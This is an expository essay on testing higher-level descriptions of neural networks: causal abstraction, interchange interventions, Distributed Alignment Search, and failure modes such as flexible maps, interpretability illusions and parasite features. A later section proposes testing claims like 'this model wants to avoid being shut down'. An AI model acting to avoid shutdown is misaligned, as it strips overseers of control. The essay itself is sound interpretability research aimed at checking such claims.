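Pretraining loss is a simpler candidate for a coarse-grained variable. Berti and colleagues report that models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters often performed about equally well on a task once they had reached the same loss, so knowing a model's size added little to predicting its performance once its loss was known. But they also cite a case in which two models had the same loss and very different abilities, so loss alone evidently leaves out something important about what a model has learned.

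Krakauer and colleagues may be wrong to insist on internal evidence. They describe folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, as a successful theory that screens off most of neuroscience. People developed it without studying neurons, even though brains are knowledge-in systems too. A description of a model's traits would meet their basic requirement, whatever the network looked like inside, if it predicted behavior in new situations just as reliably and knowing the weights added little. Internal evidence would still help to show why the description worked and where it might fail.

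They also compared language models to calculators, called their intelligence "unproven", and warned that apparent abilities might depend on memorized examples. High test scores alone cannot resolve these doubts. Leading models had overtaken PhD-level experts on a graduate-level science test by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence as solving many problems efficiently with a few compact ideas, and a score does not show whether a model works that way.

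### How a network differs from a crystal

Anderson argued that the short laws governing the atoms in a crystal leave people much to discover about it. The corresponding laws of a language model are less clear. The code that defines its neurons and attention heads is short, but the same code with different weights can produce a completely different model. The weights determine the model's behavior, but they are billions of numbers in which training has already stored much of the information it uses. Someone who has the weights therefore has far more information about the model than a physicist who has only the laws of electrons has about a crystal.

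One could also start from the code, training data and random starting weights used to make the model, which is closer to Anderson's problem. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth could have the same effect as replacing all the starting weights with random ones. If large models are equally sensitive, predicting the details of a training run may require carrying out the whole run.

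Physicists can average over the atoms in a crystal and explain why most details don't matter, partly because the atoms are interchangeable. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a language model, whose weights are not interchangeable. Language models also have no known counterpart to broken symmetry, the mechanism behind Anderson's best examples.

Other differences make networks easier to understand than crystals. Developers choose some of the higher-level behavior in advance, for example when they train a model to be a polite assistant. Researchers can also copy a network, rerun it on the same input, and change any number inside it, which physicists cannot do with the electrons in a superconductor. Networks are unusually easy to take apart, and Anderson thought taking a system apart was often fruitful even where building it up from its parts was hopeless.

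The argument for a behavioral science of AI starts from the premise that knowing a model's parts is not enough, in practice, to know its behavior. This is true if the parts are raw weights and the behavior includes responses to prompts that nobody has tried, but false for any single prompt that someone can run. The history of sudden jumps adds little support for the premise, since that dispute was about predicting large models from small ones. Features and circuits, which are larger parts than weights, could still provide the missing short description of the model's behavior. Behavioral researchers face the same difficulty, because they too can try only a tiny fraction of the 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts and need regularities that extend to the rest.

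## How can a higher-level description of a network be tested?

Suppose a network trained to add three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, always gets the right answer. It might add *a* and *b* first and then *c*, or it might start with *b* and *c*. Both procedures always give the same answer, so nobody could tell from the answers which one the network follows. A researcher may be able to tell by changing the network's activations partway through the calculation. Causal abstraction makes this kind of test precise. A simpler causal model is a causal abstraction of a more detailed one when matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

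### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that calculates its value from the others. The procedure that starts with *a* and *b* has an intermediate variable S and an output O, with the mechanisms

S = a + b
O = S + c.

A network is a causal model too. Its variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and its code and weights supply the mechanisms.

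An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the mechanism that normally determines it, and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and O is 6. If we set S to 9, *a* and *b* are still 1 and 2, but O becomes 12. No ordinary input puts the procedure in this state, which is why interventions can distinguish procedures that give the same answer on every ordinary input.

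Comparing a network with a proposed algorithm requires two maps. An abstraction map, τ (tau), turns each state of the network into a state of the algorithm. A second map, ω (omega), turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. We can then find the effect of an intervention in two ways. We can intervene on the network, let it finish, and translate the result with τ, or we can translate the intervention with ω and carry it out on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both methods always give the same state of the algorithm.

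Israeli and Goldenfeld set the same kind of condition for their coarse-grained cellular automata. Causal abstraction also requires the two levels to still match after someone intervenes partway through the computation.

### The definitions

The condition first appeared in this form in the work of Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. They allowed for chance, so their definition compares probabilities. A simple model Y is an "exact transformation" of a detailed model X if

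τ(P_X^do(i)) = P_Y^do(ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i.

Here P_X^do(i) is the probability distribution over the states of X after intervention i, and applying τ to it gives a distribution over the states of Y. Every allowed intervention on Y must be the translation, under the map ω, of at least one intervention on X. ω must also preserve order, so if one intervention does everything another does and more, their translations must be related in the same way. Without this ordering requirement, leaving the detailed model alone could count as intervening on the simple one.

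Rubenstein and colleagues proved that averages can satisfy the definition. Their theorem would cover heaters that warm several rooms, if the effects add up and every heater contributes the same total warmth, however that warmth is divided among the rooms. The average heater setting then determines how much the heaters raise the average temperature. But if one heater is stronger than the others, two ways of producing the same average setting can have different effects, so a model that uses only the average fails. Total cholesterol, whose abstraction map is τ(LDL, HDL) = LDL + HDL, fails as a cause of heart disease for the same reason, and early experiments on it gave contradictory results.

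Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformation is too permissive. For example, X₂ might copy X₁ in one model and be independent of it in another. Suppose the only allowed interventions are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. Because ω can be chosen freely, it can match "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1". Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, although X₁ affects X₂ only in the first.

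Their remedy was to let τ determine ω. Write Rst(x) for the set of detailed states in which the variables X have the values x. Then

ω_τ(X ← x) = (Y ← y) when τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y).

In words, two interventions match if the detailed states compatible with one translate into exactly the simple states compatible with the other. The simple model M_H is a τ-abstraction of the detailed model M_L if τ reaches every state of M_H, the allowed interventions on the two models match under ω_τ, and

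τ(M_L(u, X ← x)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(X ← x))

for all outside conditions u and all allowed interventions. M_L(u, X ← x) is the state that the detailed model reaches in conditions u after the intervention, and τ_U translates the outside conditions.

Beckers and Halpern call the abstraction "strong" if every possible intervention on the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed one. They call it "constructive" if, in addition, the detailed variables fall into separate clusters, one for each simple variable, with perhaps some left over that the simple model ignores:

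τ(v) = (τ₁(z₁), …, τₙ(zₙ)),

where v is the whole detailed state and zᵢ is the state of cluster i.

They give the example of an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a simple model that records only how many people in each group voted yes. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes that group's total, so this intervention has a counterpart in the simple model. Fixing only one person's vote does not fix any total, so that intervention has no counterpart and the definition sets no requirement for it.

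Researchers have since proposed many variants. Lorenz and Tull (2026) write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that there is still no consensus on which definition suits which situation. Work on neural networks mostly uses constructive abstraction, because it assigns each variable of an algorithm to its own part of the network.

### The addition example

To test the hypothesis that the network adds *a* and *b* first, a researcher needs an alignment map, a function that matches parts or directions of the network to the variables they stand for in the algorithm. ("Alignment" here does not refer to making AI systems act as people intend.) Let G be a group of neurons that the researcher thinks stands for *a* + *b*.

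The researcher would like to set G to 9, but doesn't know which activations mean "9". An interchange intervention gets around this by borrowing them from another input. The researcher runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 7), and records the activations in G. Then the researcher runs it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), replaces the activations in G with the recorded ones, and lets the network finish. The answer depends on what G carries:

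| What G carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| a + b + c | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |

An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis, and an answer of 13 suggests that the network adds *b* and *c* first. If the source had been (4, 5, 6), a network that adds *b* and *c* first would also have output 1 + 11 = 12, so the test could not have distinguished the two procedures.

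The answer would also be 12 in a case the table omits, where G carries *a* and *b* separately and the network adds them later. Swapping G would then bring over both the 4 and the 5. To rule this out, the researcher has to look for a smaller part of G that carries *a* alone.

One swap is weak evidence, so researchers do many. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs of base and source inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after matching swaps:

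IIA = (pairs on which the outputs agree) / (all pairs tested).

If the algorithm has several intermediate variables, each test can use several sources. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that an IIA of 1 on every possible swap of every variable means all these swaps have the same effect in the algorithm as in the network.

Lower scores are harder to interpret, because outputs can agree by coincidence. If *a*, *b* and *c* are random digits from 0 to 9 and G carries *b* + *c*, the false hypothesis that it carries *a* + *b* still scores 6.7%. In a task with only two possible answers, a false hypothesis can easily score 50% or more. So an IIA means little unless it is compared with the score a wrong hypothesis would get.

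### Distributed Alignment Search

The addition example assumed that a variable has its own group of neurons. In real networks, a single variable is often spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrated the problem with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "*p* and *q*". If we write true as 1 and false as 0, the neurons are

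h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It is right for all four inputs.

In one test, the base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true). If h₁ represented *p*, copying its value from the source run into the base run would make *p* true, and the output should become "true". But the copied value is 0.60 and the base value of h₂ is 0.94, so their sum is only 1.54. The network outputs "false", so the hypothesis that h₁ represents *p* fails.

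The failure comes from looking at single neurons. Together, the two neurons contain *p* and *q* exactly, but on axes tilted by 20 degrees. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees gives *p* and *q* as the new coordinates. If we copy the first of these from the source and then return to the original axes, the neuron values are 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

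Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. If R is the rotation, h_base and h_source are the two lists of activations, and the algorithm has one variable to test, the new activations are

h_new = R⁻¹(the coordinates of R·h_source that stand for the variable, with the remaining coordinates of R·h_base).

The method starts from an arbitrary rotation R, carries out many swaps, and compares the network's answers with the algorithm's after the same swaps. It then adjusts R by gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train networks, so that the answers agree more often. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

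Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so AABB and ABCD are true and ABCC is false. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. DAS found this algorithm in the first hidden layer with an IIA of 1.00. The best assignment of variables to groups of neurons found by brute-force search scored 0.60, and the assignment closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. In the third layer, no method did much better than the 0.50 expected by chance, presumably because the network had already combined the two results.

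Testing other hypotheses helped to interpret the score of 1.00. An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and does everything else at the end also solves the task, but it scored at most 0.55. The researchers then searched the state that represented "the left pair matches" for a smaller part that carried the first object's identity. They found none, with a score of 0.51. The addition example showed why this check is needed, and the result suggests that the network stores whether the objects match rather than the identities of the objects.

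The same check had the opposite result in their second experiment. They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained it to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". The proposed algorithm works out whether the first word implies the second and reverses the answer if the sentences contain a "not". It reached an IIA of 1.00. But the state that seemed to stand for "taxi implies car" split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with a score of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the two words, much as a network might store *a* and *b* separately instead of their sum. So a description can get a perfect score and still be wrong about what the network has computed by that point.

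These scores come from the same swaps the researchers used to find the rotation. Later work has been stricter. For instance, *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) evaluates each rotation on swaps that were not used to find it.

### A price comparison in Alpaca

The original method still required researchers to guess how many coordinates a variable occupies. For a layer with 1,024 activations, they would in principle have had to run the search 1,024 times. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) changed the search so that it also learns the number of coordinates. They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to follow instructions and is small by the standards of 2026.

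They gave Alpaca a price and told it to say yes only if the item cost between, say, 2.00 and 7.00 dollars. It was right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- **Left boundary:** check whether the price is above the lower limit, and leave the rest to the final step.
- **Left and right boundary:** check both limits separately, then combine the results.
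- **Midpoint distance:** find the middle of the range and check whether the price is close enough to it.
- **Bracket identity:** store the range as a single unit and check whether the price falls inside it.

Interchange interventions can distinguish these algorithms. Suppose the base range is 2.00 to 7.00 and the price is 1.50, so the answer is no. In the source, the range is 3.00 to 8.00 and the price is 5.00. If Alpaca checks the lower limit and we copy over the result of that check, it should treat 1.50 as high enough and answer yes. If it stores a midpoint and we copy that instead, the midpoint moves from 4.50 to 5.50, farther from the price, so the answer should still be no. Copying the whole range should also leave the answer at no.

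| Algorithm | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two boundary algorithms did much better than a random rotation, and the other two only slightly better. The first boundary algorithm is a coarser version of the second, so the two don't compete. Alpaca's own mistakes also lowered the scores. It is wrong 15% of the time, so an algorithm that never errs can't match it on every swap, although a swap occasionally corrects a mistake. The scores are somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues took the best of three runs and reported the highest score at any layer and position in the text.

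Tests on new cases are better evidence. Wu and colleagues found a rotation for the lower-limit check using only the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, where it scored 0.94. It scored 0.95 on the range from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars without further adjustment. A rotation for both limits scored 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". In the last case, the match failed only in the top layers at the end of the prompt, where Alpaca was computing which word to output. These results would be surprising if the rotations had only picked up quirks of the original prompts.

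A low score would have been harder to interpret. DAS could miss a variable that the network stores in a way no rotation can isolate, and researchers can test only algorithms they have thought of. Wu and colleagues stress both points and add that even a perfect score identifies one correct description, perhaps not the only one. A very flexible search can also find apparent matches by accident.

### How other methods fit

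*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) argues that most interpretability methods are tests of causal abstraction, though researchers rarely describe them that way. The methods differ mainly in how much structure the proposed high-level model has.

A purely behavioral test uses the smallest such model, in which an input causes an output with nothing in between. If the base and the source are always the same input, each swap replaces a state with itself, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. So a behavioral description can also be a causal abstraction, one that makes no claim about intermediate steps.

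Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, adds at least one variable between input and output. Ablation methods remove or overwrite part of a network to see whether the output depends on it. In the addition example, blanking out G could show that the output depends on G, but not whether G carries *a* + *b* or *b* + *c*.

Sparse autoencoders are programs that re-express a network's activations as features, much like those in Lindsey and colleagues' study of refusals. In this framework they do the same job as the rotation in DAS, which also redescribes the activations in new variables. DAS looks for a variable that a researcher has already named, while a sparse autoencoder produces features that researchers have to interpret afterwards. Activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, is an intervention on such a variable.

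The shared framework makes it easier to see what a result leaves untested, but it doesn't make the result more reliable. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, complains that so far the theory mainly formalizes methods people were already using.

### Testing "the model wants X"

All these experiments tested small algorithms for narrow tasks. The descriptions that matter most in the argument about AI are psychological, such as "this model wants to be helpful" or "this model wants to avoid being shut down". Beckers and Halpern began their paper with a similar case, asking when a model of someone's beliefs, desires and intentions is a faithful abstraction of a model of their neurons. Lorenz and Tull write that Geiger, Harding and Icard have argued that causal abstraction provides an account of computational explanation in general. If that is right, researchers could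 test a psychological description in this way, as long as they can write it as a causal model.

"The model wants X" is not yet a causal model, because it has only one variable and no mechanism. A want leads to different actions depending on what the model believes, so the smallest useful version has three variables: a desire D, a belief B about what each action would achieve, and an action A. Its mechanism is

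A = the action that would achieve D if B were true.

A test could use a text game in which a key is behind one of two doors, red or blue, and a coin is behind the other. The prompt says where the key is and which object the player wants. In the base prompt, the key is behind the red door and the player wants it, so the model picks red. If we copy in only the state for D from a prompt in which the player wants the coin, the model should pick blue. If we copy in only the state for B from a prompt in which the key is behind the blue door, it should also pick blue. If we copy in both, it should pick red. The experiment is feasible because the task has the same logical structure as comparing two pairs of objects, which DAS handled perfectly in a small network.

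But in this game the prompt supplies the desire, and alignment researchers worry more about desires that come from training and persist across prompts. Interchange interventions can only use states that some input produces, so if a model wants X whatever the prompt, no source input will supply a different value of D. Researchers would have to vary D another way, perhaps by steering the activations or by using states from a copy of the model with different training. They would then need separate evidence that the new state represents a different desire and doesn't just damage the network.

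They would also need serious rival hypotheses, as Wu and colleagues had in the price experiment. A desire to be honest and a desire for approval will often lead to the same action, so a test should use situations in which they lead to different ones. Because a language model's output is text, someone also has to decide in advance which answers count as which action. This was trivial in the price task, but deciding whether a long answer is evasive is much harder, and any mistakes would affect the score.

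Finally, beliefs and desires might not occupy separate parts of a network. Beckers and Halpern give a physical example of this problem. An object's kinetic energy is ½mv² and its potential energy near the ground is 9.81mh, where m is its mass, v its speed and h its height. Both depend on mass, so the three quantities can't be divided into separate clusters, one for each kind of energy. The description in terms of energy still counts as a τ-abstraction if every allowed intervention sets mass, speed and height together. If a model's beliefs and desires overlap in a similar way, a search for separate states would fail even though a description in terms of both was accurate. A failed search would therefore count against the claim that the network stores desires separately from beliefs. "The model wants X" could still predict what the model does, and researchers can test those predictions without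 finding D.

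## What does passing a causal abstraction test prove?

A network can pass an interchange test because the alignment map, rather than the network, performs the algorithm's computation. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) allows only rotations of a network's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map may transform each layer's activations in any reversible way, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task.

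### Why any algorithm fits

The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
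- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a suitable map. Every input produces different activations in a layer, so the activations identify the input. A flexible enough map can re-encode them so that each coordinate identifies the input on its own.

Suppose we want to show that the network that adds *a*, *b* and *c* adds *a* and *b* first. We pick one coordinate and declare that it stands for *a* + *b*, which we can calculate from the serial number. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7). After the swap, our coordinate has the source's serial number and the others have the base's. No ordinary input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations the map translates it into. We choose ones that make the network output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the hypothesis requires. A different map could support the hypothesis that the network adds *b* and *c* first,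 by translating the same kind of combination into activations that lead to 1 + 5 + 7 = 13. Each hypothesis would pass every swap under its own map.

If the maps are unrestricted, any algorithm that gives the right answers also passes the interchange test, so the test gives no more evidence than checking the answers would.

However, the theorem shows only that such a map exists. The proof treats activations as infinitely precise numbers, which no computer can store, and someone with limited data might never find the map.

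### Untrained networks that pass

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to find such maps in practice, using a small reversible neural network as the map. One of their tasks was indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record who does the giving, then outputs the other person's name.

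They tested four small language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task during training. Yet before training, with random weights, models of all four sizes reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The search also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained versions of the two smaller models, though less accurately.

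These networks can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last assumption. They can still pass the test because IIA measures accuracy only on runs with a swap, and after a swap the map can supply activations that lead to the right name.

Flexible maps also erased differences between layers that rotations had revealed. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With flexible maps, the same algorithm scored almost perfectly in every layer, and even an untrained network scored over 80%.

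The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. The right answer to the task depended on three comparisons, P, Q and R, and was "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is logically the same as "Q and (P or R)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow the first procedure and another to follow the second. With rotations, the procedure each network was trained to follow scored almost perfectly in the layer where they had trained it to store its variables. The other procedure scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With flexible maps, both procedures scored almost perfectly in both networks.

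This is good evidence that restricting the map can make the test more accurate. But the training had put each variable in its own group of neurons, which is an easy case for rotations.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest Pythia model through training. The model began to learn the name task at around step 3,000. Their most complex map, with eight layers, scored almost perfectly from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

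The natural interpretation is that the model gradually learned to store the relevant variable in a simple form, so the map had less to compute. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own score on the task, so even they may have learned part of the task.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any variable that a network stores in another form, and there is growing evidence that networks do this. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. But if researchers allow every map, they learn nothing when a network passes the test, and nobody has a principled way to decide which maps to allow between these extremes.

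### Many explanations of one small network

Even in a tiny network, the test may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

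The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network's neurons with a perfect IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the other direction, first finding 85 parts of the network that could each do the task alone, then interpreting the neurons in those parts as logic gates. Each part had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations.

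As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match. Choosing the simplest explanation often didn't narrow the matches to one, because several were about equally simple.

These numbers may exaggerate the problem for language models. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so one algorithm has few chances to fail where another succeeds. Training a network on several logic tasks at once also reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. But the researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

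Several algorithms can perfectly match the same network, and whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists can use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, each perfect match correctly predicts what happens when someone swaps the neurons it includes. The matches conflict only if someone claims that one of them is *the* algorithm the network uses. An alignment researcher may need that stronger claim, because two algorithms that produce the same outputs on every tested input could differ on a new one.

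### Swaps that open a new route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes another way the test can mislead, called an interpretability illusion, in which a swap changes a network's answer by a route the network does not normally use.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 when Juana does the giving and −1 when Kristi does, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 on all these prompts. Copying either neuron's value from one prompt to another therefore has no effect on the answer.

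Now suppose that DAS picks the diagonal between them, **v** = (1, 1)/√2. Swapping along a single direction gives

h_new = h_base + (**v** · h_source − **v** · h_base) **v**.

If the source activations are (1, 0) and the base activations are (−1, 0), the expression in parentheses is √2, so the swap adds (1, 1) to the base. The result is (0, 1), so the second neuron is now active and the answer changes. The diagonal seems to carry the information about who gives, but the network uses it that way only when someone intervenes.

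Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in a real language model on the name task, in a layer that contributes almost nothing according to earlier work. They think the same mechanism explains why other researchers could alter a fact the model gives by slightly changing a layer's weights, even when the layer did not seem to store that fact. The edit may work by activating a dormant pathway.

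They did not dismiss the method. On the same task, they found another direction that the model did seem to use, and they confirmed its role with further experiments on the components that write to it and read from it.

Wu, Geiger and other developers of DAS replied in 2024. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that they argued an explanation found with DAS still lets people predict and control the model. They also argued, according to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), that it is not wrong in itself to use activity that later layers ignore. A network might really store a variable along a diagonal even though later layers read only one of the two neurons.

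The second argument is right that finding an ignored component in a direction does not prove the direction is spurious. But in the two-neuron example, the second neuron never varies on ordinary prompts, so it can't be how the network normally decides between the names. The first argument supports using DAS as a tool for control, but it does not support the claim that the network follows the proposed algorithm when nobody intervenes.

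### Parasite features

In 2026, Sutter and colleagues showed that an alignment map can join a direction that only detects a property of the input to another that only steers the output, even if the network uses both for other purposes. They call the combination a parasite feature. Unlike an illusion, it requires neither a direction that later layers ignore nor one that is normally inactive.

Their main example is a false rule of English that no competent language model follows. The rule makes a verb singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one, so "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

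We can give such a model an extra neuron that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can combine the two by picking a direction at 45 degrees to both. Copying the value along that direction from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man then pushes the verb toward "are". The model seems to implement the false rule, though the added neuron affects nothing. Real models often already have a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects, so this can happen without the extra neuron.

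Sutter and colleagues proved that invertible linear maps can produce such features under fairly mild conditions. If the two directions are at right angles, a swap moves the activations along the steering direction by

λ × (d_source − d_base),

where d is the position along the detecting direction and λ is a multiplier that the map can set. The multiplier has to be large enough for the difference between a man and a woman to change the verb, but small enough that the difference between two men does not. A suitable λ exists if the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group. A rotation can't stretch distances, so it can't choose λ freely. They proved a similar theorem for rotations, but with stricter conditions.

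They used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. After rotating the activations, the map could stretch and mix two of the coordinates. They first trained it on the false gender rule, using 400 pairs of sentences, and tested it on 50 new pairs. In Pythia-1B, swaps had a strong effect across many layers. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swaps multiplied the odds of the verb the false rule required by about 17, compared with about 8 for rotations alone. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so restricting the map to rotations is not a reliable safeguard. The more flexible map multiplied the odds by about 74 when they trained it on the real rule, that the verb agrees with the subject in number.

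The second experiment is more worrying because it tested a hypothesis that, unlike the gender rule, someone might seriously propose. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, has a variable for "carry the one". If so, copying that variable's value from one sum to another should change the answer. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so there is a carry and the answer is 91. There is no carry in 18 + 11, so copying its value into the first sum should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well.

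Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think it is a parasite. First, removing the two coordinates from the model's activations lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. Second, they could use the same information about carrying to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy, although carrying has nothing to do with, for example, adding 7 to the answer. Third, when they plotted the two coordinates, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For the real rule about subjects and verbs, the two directions could line up.

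The result with other amounts is the most persuasive because it shows that the map would have appeared to reveal a carry variable even if the model had none. The removal test is weaker evidence, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama, and Sutter and colleagues note that the model might store one in a non-linear form.

### What the proposed remedies fix

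Limiting the complexity of the map directly answers the 2025 theorem. A rotation applies the same simple transformation to every state, so it can't contain a separate instruction for each pair of inputs. But it misses variables stored in more complicated ways, and it doesn't fully prevent parasites. Researchers can make the choice of limit less arbitrary by reporting how the score changes as the map becomes more complex, as people did in an earlier debate about probes, which are small programs trained to read a variable from a network's activations.

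Testing on new inputs can reveal that a map has memorized the old ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer align the algorithm with an untrained network. This suggests that the untrained network's earlier 100% depended on reusing the same names. The trained network still scored perfectly with a flexible map and reasonably well with a linear one. But parasite features can pass such tests. In one of the 2026 experiments, a map linked the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, to whether Llama judged its sentiment positive or negative. The map also worked on test sentences with new nouns and adjectives.

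Testing the map on random networks, or on trained ones that can't do the task, shows how high it can score when the network hasn't learned an algorithm for the task. If an untrained network scores 100%, the same score from a trained one is little evidence that it learned the algorithm. This control may miss parasites, because the steering direction they require might form only during training.

A better control for parasites is to try hypotheses that are certainly false, like the gender rule or a carry that adds 7. If the search can make those pass too, passing is weak evidence for a plausible hypothesis. Removing the proposed variable also helps, because it tests whether the network needs that variable in ordinary use. Neither check identifies a unique algorithm. For that, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and give a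 causal reason for anything it omits. This should eliminate some rival explanations, but the researchers doubt that a unique explanation is always achievable.

### What to conclude from a pass or a fail

A pass shows that the algorithm and the map together predict how the output changes under the tested swaps. That is enough for someone who only wants to change the output. But a parasite feature can also pass, so the claim that the network itself uses the variable needs more evidence. The map should be simple and work on new inputs. False hypotheses and untrained networks should score much lower, and removing the variable should damage the network's ordinary performance. Even then, a different algorithm may fit equally well.

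A failed test is evidence against the claim that the network stores a particular variable in a particular place and in a form the map can reach. It can also mean that the search went wrong. In the 2025 experiments, a flexible map scored only about 50% for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, although further tests suggested that the network's activations did contain that information. When the researchers repeated the name task on five Pythia models trained from different random seeds, the search found no good match in one of them, even with a complex map, although that model had learned the task.

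Passing a causal abstraction test therefore isn't enough to make a higher-level description valid. If researchers use a very flexible map to find an "honesty" variable in a model, that gives them almost no further reason to call the model honest. If they find no such variable, they have less reason to think they could monitor or edit the model's honesty, but describing the model as honest may still predict what it does, as with "the model wants X".

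## What did neuroscience and psychology learn about choosing a level?

Brain researchers have argued for decades about whether to start with an animal's behavior or its neurons. A brain, like a language model, has too many interacting parts to follow one by one, so these researchers' experience is some evidence about where AI researchers should start.

### Feathers and electric fish

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues made a well-known case for starting with behavior. (John Krakauer later co-wrote the paper on emergence in language models.) They complained that neuroscientists, excited by new tools for recording neurons and switching them on and off, had begun to treat behavior as an afterthought. Switching off a circuit can show that an animal needs it for some task, but not what the circuit computes. They argued that researchers should usually work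 out the steps behind a behavior through careful behavioral experiments before looking for the neurons that carry them out.

Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. Krakauer and colleagues add that someone who has watched birds flap their wings can sensibly ask what feathers contribute to a wing, but someone who had only an ostrich feather would probably never guess that flight exists. The ostrich feather example is a little unfair to neuroscientists who study circuits, since they have usually seen the animal behave and they examine more than one part at a time.

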